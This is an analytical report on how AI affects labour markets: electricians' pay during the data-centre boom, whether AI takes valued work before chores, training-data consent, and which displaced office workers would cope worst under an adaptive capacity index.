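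Automating paperwork should not hurt tradespeople, since customers rarely pay them for it. But by Autor and Thompson's reasoning, if software found the fault and explained the repair, people with less training could do the rest, and pay could fall as it did for inventory clerks. Payscale, which sells pay data, says in *The skilled trades are having a media moment* that no algorithm can replace an experienced technician's diagnostic skill, but it offers no test of this. Diagnosis means reasoning from symptoms to causes, which is closer to what AI already does well than pulling cable is, so licences may end up protecting electricians' pay as much as manual skill does.

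### A boom in one part of construction

American spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105 billion in October 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*), having passed spending on office buildings in April 2025. But data centres make up only about 5% of all construction spending, which the Census Bureau put at an annual rate of $2,186 billion in September, 2.7% less than a year earlier. Spending on non-residential building, excluding data centres and their power supply, was 11.3% lower in May 2026 than a year before, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

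Employment shows the same split. Drawing on official figures, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* that contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on data centres, factories and offices gained 80,600. She also cites a KPMG analysis of federal pay data for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists. In the 12 states with the most data-centre construction, their weekly pay rose by nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% for all industries nationwide. Some of that increase may come from longer hours, since developers in a hurry pay for overtime.

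Homebuilders are competing for the same crews. On average across nine trades, 47% of them reported shortages in September 2026, up from 42% in April 2025. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, nevertheless blames the slump in homebuilding mostly on mortgage rates and house prices. He says that projects elsewhere in construction are "being held back" (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*).

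Most of the data-centre work ends when the building opens. Snow (2026) reports in *AI is great if you're an electrician* that the largest projects need up to 4,000 workers at the peak of construction. The developers of one such site, in Abilene, Texas, must create at least 57 permanent full-time jobs under their contract.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* has a better estimate of the lasting effect. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright assembled data on about 1,500 American data centres and compared places that got one with places where developers announced one and then cancelled it. Counties that attract data centres were already growing faster than others, so a simple comparison would overstate the gains. They found that a typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs, mostly in data processing and telecommunications, and that wages did not change.

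That null result for wages is compatible with the KPMG figures, because Bahar and Wright followed county employment and wages up to 2024, mostly after the buildings had opened, while KPMG looked at particular trades during the building rush. Together, the findings suggest that a data centre raises electricians' pay during construction and does little for local pay afterwards.

Many electricians follow the work to the next site. At the peak of demand in Kansas City, the local electricians' union had 1,200 travelling workers in addition to about 3,700 members of its own, according to the public radio station KCUR (2026). But the supply of new sites depends on AI companies' spending and on local politics, and more than 100 American communities have already passed moratoriums on data centres. An apprentice who started in 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031, when Snow thinks the hardest phase of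 construction may be winding down.

### Job openings and pay

Construction employers had 259,000 job openings at the end of October 2026, 32% more than a year earlier (Phillips, 2026, *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October*). That increase is measured from a low point, as the trade magazine ENR described openings in October 2025 as among the lowest sustained levels since before the pandemic. Construction hiring in February 2026 was the slowest on record, according to Construction Owners, and openings in August were still below their highs of three years earlier (NAHB, 2026, *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring*). NAHB, the American homebuilders' association, also says that immigration enforcement has kept some workers away from building sites, so a rise in openings can reflect a loss of workers as well as new demand.

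The monthly figures vary too much to show a trend on their own. They fell from 299,000 in July to 251,000 in August, then rose to about 310,000 in September before falling again in October. Unemployment is a steadier indicator. It was 3.6% in construction in October, compared with 4.1% overall, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026).

Reports of a huge shortage of electricians are often based on a misreading of the official projections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 72,700 openings for electricians a year until 2035, but an opening also appears whenever an electrician retires or changes occupation, and employers may fill every one. Snow calls an earlier projection of annual openings, 81,000, a shortage. The Bureau expects the number of jobs to grow by 75,900 over the decade, from 821,000, so only about a tenth of the openings are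 for additional electricians. This 9% growth is still faster than the 3% projected for all occupations.

Pay in the trades is decent and, for most people, not spectacular:

| United States, May 2025 | Median annual pay | Mean annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $63,190 | |
| Construction trades workers | $58,150 | |
| Construction and extraction occupations | | $65,360 |
| Business and financial occupations | | $95,230 |
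| All occupations | $50,980 | $69,770 |

The trades pay more than the typical American job but less than the average, because very high earners, most of them outside the trades, pull the average up. The averages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey that leaves out overtime pay and the self-employed, so it understates what electricians earn on data-centre sites with long shifts. Payscale's result is less favourable to the trades because it compares their median of $57,000 with $62,608 for full-time workers only.

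*AI boom is fueling demand for skilled trades* (Fore, 2026) repeats Rowe's account of three electricians under 30 who earned between $240,000 and $280,000 a year at a data centre in Texas. This may well be true, but only a tenth of American electricians earn more than $108,510.

Pay growth is uneven as well. In Payscale's data, pay rose 8.6% in a year for refrigeration technicians, 1.2% for mid-level electricians and 0.8% for mid-level plumbers. These national figures fit with KPMG's if the big increases are going mainly to people on data-centre projects. KPMG found a similar gap among electrical contractors, with pay in early 2026 rising 6.7% a year at non-residential firms and 2.6% at residential ones.

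### What crowding would do to pay

If displaced office workers moved into a trade in large numbers, they would compete with the people already there. The size of the effect depends on the wage elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which the number of workers employers want changes when the wage rises by 1%. It is negative, because employers want fewer workers when wages are higher. For small changes:

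$$\text{change in wage} \approx \frac{s - d}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $s$ is the percentage growth in the number of workers, $d$ is the percentage change in how many workers employers want at the old wage, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. Suppose newcomers enlarge the electrical trade by 5%, or about 41,000 people, and demand does not change. With an elasticity of −0.5, wages fall by about 10%, which would cost the median electrician roughly $6,300 a year. With an elasticity of −1, they fall by about 5%. If demand changes at the same time, so does the result:

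| Demand for the trade's work | Wage change, elasticity −0.5 | Wage change, elasticity −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 3% | −4% | −2% |
| Stays the same | −10% | −5% |
| Falls by 3% | −16% | −8% |

At an elasticity of −0.5, the trade would earn about 5% less in total, even with 5% more workers. Customers would gain from cheaper repairs.

Both elasticities are illustrative. Demand is probably inelastic for emergencies, since a household with a burst pipe will hire a plumber at almost any price and won't need a second one if prices fall. It is probably more elastic for work that people can postpone, such as rewiring a kitchen. Widespread office layoffs could also reduce demand, because people who lose their salaries put off renovating.

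There is some evidence against such a simple calculation. If it also works in reverse, wages should have risen in the American counties where immigration enforcement shrank the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013. Osmonbekov reports that KPMG found no such rise. Those counties built fewer homes, and the price of new ones rose by 12 to 17% within three years. One likely reason is that construction workers are not interchangeable, so electricians have fewer buildings to wire when there are too few labourers to dig and carry.

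By the same reasoning, office workers who enter the trades would not immediately push down the pay of qualified electricians, and might make them more productive. The newcomers would start as helpers and apprentices and compete with other helpers, who are among the lowest-paid people in construction. Plumbers' helpers, for example, earn $43,730 on average.

### What slows people down

Becoming an electrician usually takes a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with classes and about 2,000 hours of paid work each year. Most states then require a licence. Apprentices also need an employer or a union programme to take them on, which happens less often when firms are barely hiring. Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose by more than 70% between 2022 and 2024, according to Snow, but more applications don't increase the number of places.

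Moving into a trade is harder in mid-career. A 45-year-old paralegal who began training in 2027 would qualify at 49 or 50, in a job that involves kneeling, climbing and lifting components weighing up to 50 pounds. In many parts of the United States, a new heating and cooling technician earns $20 to $25 an hour, or $41,600 to $52,000 for a full year, according to Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis*. Someone who had earned the average pay in business and financial occupations would lose about half their income at the start.

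Location is an obstacle too. Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, says data-centre building is increasingly concentrated in a few regions, particularly Northern Virginia and Texas. A single 22-year-old can move there for two years more easily than a parent with a mortgage in Ohio.

These barriers protect tradespeople's pay for a few years, but they also delay the response to any change in demand. People who enrol during a boom qualify several years later, whether or not the boom has lasted.

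### Robots

Electricians are safe from chatbots partly because chatbots can't do physical work, but robots might remove that protection. Elon Musk and other business leaders have suggested that robots could eventually automate parts of the trades. Fore, a journalist, thinks this is likely to be years away, but that is not a forecast from robotics research. The Bureau's explanation for its projection of 9% growth covers solar power, the electricity grid and data centres but not robots, so the projection is not evidence about them either.

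Robots would probably not start doing all kinds of trade work at once. A large data centre is much easier for a robot to work in than a hundred-year-old house, because it has long rows of nearly identical equipment, no residents and wiring that is still exposed. High pay also gives developers more reason to buy machines. The best-paid work of the present boom could therefore be among the first to be automated, and repairs in old buildings among the last.

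Robots are creating some work in the trades, because people have to install and repair them. Fore reports that job advertisements for robotics technicians have risen by 107% since late 2022, citing figures from the recruitment company Randstad. Randstad earns money by filling such jobs, and a large percentage rise can come from a small starting number.

Forecasts that robots are years away from doing this work are reassuring to a 55-year-old electrician, but less so to a 19-year-old who starts an apprenticeship in 2027 and may still be working in the 2070s. Nobody can say what robots will be able to do by then.

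### Whether to learn a trade

For an individual young person, the advice is often good. Apprentices earn while they train and need no university degree. Qualified electricians are paid more than the typical worker, and they can work on car chargers, heat pumps and the grid if data-centre building slows. The drawbacks, as Fore describes, are physical strain, irregular hours, gaps between projects and sometimes having to move, though someone who likes practical work may not mind them.

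Switching to a trade is a much weaker remedy if millions of people do it. Axios compares two lists from a Microsoft study, the 40 occupations AI is most able to affect and the 40 it is least able to affect. The first group, nearly all office jobs, employs about 11 million Americans, and the second, nearly all manual jobs, employs about 5.5 million. If a tenth of the first group moved into the second, the second would grow by 20%. If demand for these workers didn't change, their wages would fall by about 17% with a constant labor demand elasticity of −1, or 31% with −0.5. The fall would be smaller in practice, because people would spread over many more occupations than these 40.

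The electrical trade alone could absorb few of the people who can't find white-collar work. A tenth of the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counts as missing would be 150,000 people, twice the number of electrician jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the country to add in ten years. Newcomers could also replace retiring electricians, but school-leavers would otherwise have taken many of those jobs.

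Jennifer Schwab Wangers makes a similar case for caution in a Kiplinger article, and her view carries some weight because she is president of a company that sells technical training. She wants income support and help finding jobs alongside the courses, since large retraining programmes have often left displaced workers earning less than they did before.

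## Whether AI takes paid work and leaves the chores

A chatbot can write a short story, but it can't do physical work such as rewiring a kitchen or emptying a dishwasher. Joanna Maciejewska, a science-fiction and fantasy writer who lives in Virginia, wrote the best-known version of the resulting complaint on 29 March 2024. She wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes "so that I can do art and writing", and not the reverse. The web specialist Hidde de Vries copied the post from Threads. She posted it on X the same day, according to WIST (2026), an online collection of quotations, and that version had nearly 3 million views in under a week, according to Upworthy.

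Maciejewska called the direction of AI wrong, but she did not object to automation itself. The strongest version of the complaint is that developers could have started with tasks nobody enjoys, but started instead with work that gives people both income and satisfaction. They also built their systems from examples made by writers, artists and programmers. An illustrator who loses commissions to AI loses both income and enjoyable work, and still has the same chores to do.

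The complaint combines three claims that researchers can test separately:

- AI reaches paid work before unpaid work.
- AI reaches work that people value before work they would gladly give up.
- Developers and employers give the work to AI without the agreement of the people who do it.

### Why paid screen work comes first

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and two universities, describes how developers train a model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, or on problems where a program can check the answer. Both stages favour office work, because people have stored reports, contracts and computer code as files for decades, but hardly anyone has recorded how they do chores such as folding shirts.

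Office work also starts and ends on a screen, and the results are often easy to check. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists easily checked results among the properties that make a task likely to be exposed to AI, along with having explicit steps and being easy to divide up under a person's direction. Software tests, for example, help an AI developer train a model and later help the customer decide whether to trust it.

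A household robot that cost $20,000, lasted five years and saved an hour of chores a day would cost about $11 for each hour saved, and many families would rather do the chores than pay that. A firm that pays an analyst $40 an hour to write reports is already spending money on the work, and a developer can sell the same software to every such firm.

AI companies are open about wanting this market. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the artificial general intelligence it hopes to build as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that common tests of AI agents reflect the same priority. OpenAI's GDPval selects tasks for their economic value, and another test prices each of its 400 tasks by multiplying a senior expert's hours by the market wage. Tests built this way give unpaid housework no weight.

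Even so, whether generative AI can do a task depends more on whether it is screen work or physical work than on whether it is paid. Generative AI hardly affects the paid work of cooks, while plenty of unpaid work, such as filling in a tax return, happens on a screen. Some people also wash, cook and clean for a living, usually for low pay. A machine that did the laundry, as Maciejewska would prefer, would free her afternoon but could put a hotel laundry worker out of a job.

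### How much AI use is personal

Most messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT have nothing to do with a job. Chatterji and colleagues used AI to sort about 1.1 million sampled conversations, so that no person had to read them, and estimated the daily totals:

| Daily ChatGPT messages | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not for work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
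| For work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |

Work messages more than tripled even as their share of ChatGPT messages fell. The share fell mostly because existing users changed what they asked for, not because new users had different habits.

The work share of ChatGPT use kept falling until December 2025 (Axios, *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads*, 2026), and the balance between work and personal use followed past trends in early 2026 (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, 2026). A larger share of Claude use is for work, but personal use is growing there too. It rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on the Claude website between November 2025 and February 2026 (Anthropic, March 2026). Anthropic's June 2026 report, which also covers a newer product for longer tasks, puts personal use at about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

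These shares understate the use of AI for work. The ChatGPT figures leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* says they probably underrepresent business and technical use. Counting messages also gives a request for a pancake recipe the same weight as a request for a 30-page report.

People also want different things from AI at home. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it. Outside work, they mostly ask for information. For example, requests to Claude for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, but the people who send them still have to cook. Personal use therefore shows that AI doesn't serve only employers, but it provides little evidence about whether AI relieves anyone of housework.

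Some personal use of AI also replaces paid work. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a will counts as a personal user, but a paralegal may have lost a client. In the survey in Anthropic's June report, 27% of respondents said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. The respondents were about 9,700 regular Claude users, 30% of them in computing jobs, so the figure for the general public is probably lower.

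### What workers would hand over

Plenty of paid work is tedious, so AI could reach paid work before chores and still take mostly the parts people dislike. To find out which tasks people want to give up, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford built a database called WORKBank for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025 they surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 O*NET tasks that can be done on a computer.

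Workers rated only tasks they knew well. For each one, they rated from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely) how much they would want an AI system to do it for them if it could do all of it. Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job.

The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. Workers most often wanted automation to free up time for higher-value work, a reason they chose in 69% of the answers that rated a task 3 or higher. In arts, design and media, however, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One participant in that group wanted help with repetitive parts of the workflow but "No content creation". Maciejewska's complaint therefore fits creative workers much better than office workers in general.

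Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI specialists rate how well the systems of early 2025 could do each task. Combining the two ratings gives four zones:

| Zone | Do workers want AI to do it? | Could AI do it in early 2025? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| Research opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| Low priority | No | No | 12.6% |

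Nearly a third of the tasks were in the red-light zone, where AI could do work that people wanted to keep. That share should grow as the software improves. If AI could do every task on the list, the zone would include all the low-priority tasks and cover 44% of the total.

But AI did slightly better on the tasks workers wanted to hand over. The correlation between workers' desire to automate a task and AI's ability to do it was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship. If AI were especially good at the work people value, the correlation should have been negative.

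Shao and colleagues then looked at where investment goes, using 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups. They matched each company with the tasks of its intended users and found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, where workers' desire for automation was low. They call this a critical mismatch. But those two zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks. Picking tasks at random would have given about the same result, so start-ups seem to be ignoring workers' wishes more than going against them.

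The matching is also rough. An AI model matched companies to tasks from short company descriptions, and the only test was whether the people who do a task were the company's intended customers. A firm that sells illustrators a tool for organising their files could count as a match for drawing.

WORKBank has other limits:

- The researchers recruited mostly through Upwork, LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for paid surveys. Their sample is younger than the workforce in the same occupations.
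- They covered 104 of the 287 computer-based occupations they had identified, some with only ten people.
- People who do the same task often disagree about it. Differences between tasks explain only about 5% of the variation in answers, so the average for any single task is uncertain.
- The zones use a more generous definition of wanting automation than the 46.1% figure, since 56% of tasks count as wanted there.
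- Some workers may have held back their real views because they feared for their jobs.

The share of tasks in each zone barely changed when Shao and colleagues kept only the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings. That is mildly reassuring, but they chose those tasks partly because raters agreed about them.

### Pointless tasks and enjoyable ones

Newer research gives the complaint a little more support. Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 American workers how they experienced 171 computer tasks, then had an AI model imitate their ratings for about 10,000 more. Tasks likely to be exposed to AI, judging by patents, scored higher for happiness and for freedom in how to do them. Less exposed tasks involved more contact with people, such as building relationships or noticing how someone feels. The exposed tasks also scored higher for creativity, but not when the researchers used only the human ratings.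 The researchers counted differences as small as 0.1 points on a five-point scale, so the study is better evidence that AI exposure is slightly greater for enjoyable tasks than that AI is taking all of them.

In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked the same 202 workers which of the 171 tasks felt pointless, unnecessary or only for show. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers' wish to hand it to AI was 0.39 points higher out of five. Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' vital signs less so.

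A task that feels pointless to the worker can still be useful. Ghia and colleagues note that a dull record may let somebody trace a mistake later. Drafting legal documents was among the tasks that felt most pointless, though some people train for years to do it. A paralegal might happily give up drafting contracts and then find that it was the part of the job that justified the salary.

JobBench builds on WORKBank to test AI on work that people want to hand over. Its 130 tasks come from 35 occupations in which workers, on average, favoured automation. Reporters who responded to WORKBank most wanted help checking facts against source material, while the GDPval task for reporters is to edit an article from sources that someone has already gathered.

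In May 2026 the best system scored 45.9% on the main part of JobBench, while leading models scored above 70 on GDPval. The gap doesn't show that AI is worse at chores than at valued work. Li and colleagues deliberately made the JobBench tasks harder by including conflicting documents, and an answer earns credit on a point only if every step behind it is right. They also favoured occupations with large total wages, so pay still influenced the selection. Companies have since released stronger models.

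Workers' wishes matter only if someone acts on them, and employers usually choose the software. On 47.5% of the WORKBank tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the AI specialists thought necessary. An employer who follows the specialists would save more money, at least at first.

### Training data and consent

The claim about consent is strongest where AI was trained on the work of the people who used to do the job. Developers trained their models on books, articles, pictures and code, mostly without asking the people who made them. Many creators object that they received nothing, that the models now compete with them for clients, and that they have no practical way to remove their work from a model already trained on it.

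Developers reply that a model learns general patterns, much as a student learns to write by reading, and doesn't store a copy of each work. They add that no single novel or drawing makes much difference among billions of examples, and that asking every owner for permission would be impossible.

Comparing a model to a student is reasonable as an account of learning, but it ignores scale. A student who reads a thousand novels becomes one more novelist, whereas a model can take on every client at once. Similarly, one illustrator's drawings may add almost nothing to a model, but a model trained without any illustrators' drawings could not illustrate, so illustrators have a stronger claim as a group than individually.

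Judges have considered a narrower question, whether the copying breaks copyright law. In June 2025 an American federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in a case against Anthropic that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 per book. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because AI output could flood the market for the originals. Neither ruling binds other American judges. In the European Union, companies may generally mine published text and images for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out.

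Some developers also buy licences, as OpenAI did from the news publishers Axel Springer in 2023 and News Corp in 2024. But the money goes to whoever owns the copyright, often a publisher or an employer. A paralegal who has drafted contracts for 20 years typically owns the copyright to none of them, and a translator may have signed away the rights to every text.

Copyright also does not cover know-how. In the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant seems to have passed on the know-how of the best customer-support agents to beginners. Those agents had agreed to answer customers, but probably not to train the assistant.

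Other lawyers, doctors and programmers accept pay from AI companies to write model answers in their own field and grade the software's attempts. Li and colleagues hired professionals in a similar way to help write their test tasks and the checklists for marking them. The pay can be good, and someone who refuses changes nothing if a colleague accepts. But a few hundred lawyers who accept can help automate work that many thousands of others depend on for a living, and those others have no say in the decision.

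Much the same applies to people who use AI at work. In a sense, they agree to hand over each task, but a freelancer in Hasan's "adoption bind" can hardly refuse to use AI while competitors keep using it.

### Cheaper expertise

There is a case for welcoming AI's arrival in offices first, because the workers exposed to it earn more than average. If AI lowers the price of what they sell, the savings go to customers who on average earn less. Automating cleaning or care first would have put some of the lowest-paid workers at risk.

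Some of the evidence fits this. About 10% of ChatGPT messages ask for tutoring or teaching, which many families cannot afford, and ChatGPT use has grown relatively fast in low- and middle-income countries. *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (Axios, 2026) reports on a sample of more than 800,000 work messages from American business users. Excluding generic tasks such as writing emails, about 44% of the requests tied to an occupation involved work that normally belongs to a profession other than the user's, such as explaining regulations or doing financial calculations.

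An expert loses income from such a request only if the person would otherwise have paid for advice. A café owner who asks about a food-safety rule may never have intended to pay a lawyer, in which case the owner gains and no lawyer loses. If the café used to pay for an hour of advice each month, the owner saves that fee and the lawyer loses it. We can't tell from the message data which case applies.

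The argument is also weaker than the average pay figures suggest. Many exposed workers, such as typists and payroll clerks, are not well paid, and freelancers who sell logos for a few dollars are poorer than most of their clients. Chatterji and colleagues also found that well-educated people in highly paid professions were substantially more likely to use ChatGPT for work, so some of the gain goes to people who could already afford advice.

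The gains are also spread thinly, while the losses fall on particular people. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. That comes to less than $300 for each American. A translator who loses half of a $50,000 income has lost more than 80 times that amount, and would need to save a great deal on services such as legal advice to come out ahead.

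## Which workers lose most when a job disappears

Some people who lose a job find a similar one within weeks, and others earn less for the rest of their working lives. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work or cut their position, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026). That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. The survey does not count losses caused by AI separately.

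By January 2026, 66.1% of these people had work again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the workforce. The share back in work fell with age, from 72.9% among people aged 25 to 54 to 57.3% among those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% among those aged 65 and over, though some of the oldest may have wanted to retire. Of the people who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, compared with 62% two years earlier.

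### Pay years after a layoff

Researchers who follow displaced workers for longer find that the loss often lasts. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews this research. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) and several later teams found that earnings can stay lower for more than a decade. Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that people who had been with their employer longest lost most, and that their losses could last up to 20 years. Another study found that displaced workers had a higher risk of dying.

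In one study, young men who lost their jobs earned 18.3% less at first and 9.1% less after five years. Earlier research put lasting losses for older workers at 10 to 18%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $5,000 to $9,000 a year, or $75,000 to $135,000 over 15 years.

Long-serving workers lose more partly because some of their pay rewards knowledge that the next employer doesn't need. Losses also depend on the next job. People who moved into more skilled work caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less skilled work never did. Findings on education conflict. One study found that graduates lost 20% of their pay and people who had not finished high school lost 3%, but Swedish research found smaller losses among the better educated.

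Losing a job to AI could be worse than losing one in an ordinary mass layoff. A bookkeeper whose factory closes can keep the books somewhere else, but if software does the bookkeeping, other employers also need fewer bookkeepers. The losses could be milder if firms shrink by not replacing people who leave, which spares long-serving staff. They could also be milder because AI's effects may be spread across the country, whereas plant closures often hit one town. Jacobson and colleagues found larger losses in regions where employment was growing slowly.

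Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, describes a study he wrote with Kogan and others that followed individual American workers' earnings from 1980 to 2010 to measure the effects of earlier technology. Labour-saving technology lowered the earnings of people already in the affected jobs, with or without a degree, in both services and manufacturing. Technology that increased demand for an occupation raised newcomers' earnings but modestly lowered those of existing workers, with the largest losses among older workers and those who were well paid for their occupation.

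So the number of paralegals could grow while many experienced paralegals end up worse off, if the new jobs go to people who know how to supervise AI agents. So far, American payroll data have shown beginners losing ground instead.

### How the adaptive capacity index works

Manning and Aguirre wanted to know which exposed workers would cope worst if they did lose their jobs. They define adaptive capacity as the ability to get through a job change with as little harm as possible, and they score it for 356 American occupations that cover 95.9% of the workforce. The index has four components:

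- Savings are the occupation's median net liquid wealth, which means total wealth minus the value of homes, businesses and vehicles and minus unsecured debt. People with savings can search for longer before they have to take a job.
- Transferable skills measure how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations.
- Local job density is the number of workers per square mile in the places where people in the occupation live. Denser areas usually offer more jobs to choose from.
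- Age is the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

The skills component is a weighted average. For occupation $i$:

$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j E_j \, S_{ij} \, (1+g_j)}{\sum_j E_j \, (1+g_j)}$$

Here $E_j$ is the number of workers in another occupation $j$, $S_{ij}$ is how similar its skill profile is to that of occupation $i$, and $g_j$ is the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for it from 2024 to 2034. Suppose there were only two other occupations, one with 3 million workers and a similarity of 0.9, the other with 1 million and a similarity of 0.5. With no growth, $T_i$ would be 0.80. If the larger occupation were projected to shrink by 20%, $T_i$ would fall to 0.78.

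The four components come in different units, so after trimming extreme values, Manning and Aguirre convert each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations an occupation is above or below the average. They then reverse the sign for age and average the four scores with equal weights. For example, a hypothetical occupation with z-scores of −0.8 for savings, −0.5 for skills, +0.2 for density and +0.9 for the share of older workers has a mean of (−0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.9) ÷ 4 = −0.5. Finally, they convert this mean to a rank among all workers, so an occupation scores 20 out of 100 if 20% of workers are in occupations with a lower mean.

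### Exposed workers who could cope and those who could not

Manning and Aguirre combine adaptive capacity with exposure by looking at the most exposed quarter of workers, whose occupations score at least 46% on the beta measure from Eloundou and colleagues. Of these 37.1 million people, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity.

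If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about 18.5 million of the exposed workers would be above the median for capacity and about 9.3 million would be in the bottom quarter. Exposed workers are therefore better placed than average, mostly because they have more savings. The correlation between exposure and capacity is 0.50. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026), which rebuilt the index with free data instead of a commercial source, found a correlation of 0.47.

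The averages hide a split between professionals and clerks whose exposure is similar:

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
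| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants* | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

*Excludes executive secretaries.

About 86% of the 6.1 million, or roughly 5.2 million, are women, as Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. The whole group makes up 3.9% of workers in the average metropolitan area and 6.9% in the most affected. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many administrative staff. In San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the share is only 2.9%. A secretary in Laramie would probably find it harder to recover from a layoff than a programmer in San Jose, although layoffs at technology firms get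 more attention.

### From 3.3 million to 6.1 million

An earlier version of Manning and Aguirre's paper put the vulnerable group at 3.3 million workers, or 2.5% of the workforce, compared with 6.1 million, or 4.2%, in the current version. The earlier version covered 300 occupations and 91.9% of the workforce, and the current version's wider coverage probably explains some of the increase. But the difference of 2.8 million is also close to the number of general office clerks, who score 22, just below the cutoff of 25. If the earlier sample left clerks out, or ranked them a few points higher, they alone would account for most of the difference.

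The total is sensitive because the method counts an occupation's workers all together or not at all. Adding up the exposed occupations below different capacity cutoffs gives:

| Cutoff for low capacity | Vulnerable workers |
|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | 2.3 million |
| Bottom 25% | 6.1 million |
| Bottom 35% | 7.4 million |

Office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents, who all score between 22 and 24, make up 3.8 million of the 6.1 million workers. Translators have the highest exposure of any low-capacity occupation on the list, but they fall outside the official count because they score 29. The finding that clerical workers are the least protected of the highly exposed is much firmer than any particular total, and Manning and Aguirre report that it held up when they built the index in other ways.

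### Doubts about the index

The index does not predict who will lose a job, and nobody has yet tested it on people displaced by AI. The Bureau's survey offers only a rough check, because its job groups are broad and its displaced workers lost their jobs for many reasons. Its results do not clearly support the index. Among long-serving workers displaced between 2023 and 2025, 69.2% of those from sales and office jobs had found work by January 2026, compared with 65.3% of those from management and professional jobs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Clerical workers may still do worse in other ways, such as taking lower pay because they can't afford to keep looking.

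Papanikolaou objects that the index leaves out housing wealth, the main form of saving for many households, and gives all four components the same weight without evidence that they matter equally. Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity. Occupational averages also hide differences between people. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco with varied experience is likely to cope better than a 56-year-old with the same title who has spent a whole career at one small company.

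The skills component could mislead most if AI affects many office jobs at once. A payroll clerk's skills are close to those of other clerks, which counts as a strength in the index. But if AI reduces demand for all clerks, a payroll clerk who switches jobs only moves from one shrinking occupation to another. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index is most useful when layoffs are fairly isolated and related occupations remain stable.

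### People who are never hired

The index counts youth as an advantage because older workers find it harder to retrain, move or change occupation. That makes sense for people who already have a job, but the index is of little use for graduates who can't get hired, because they have no occupation to score. As earlier sections explained, these graduates may account for a large part of any loss from AI.

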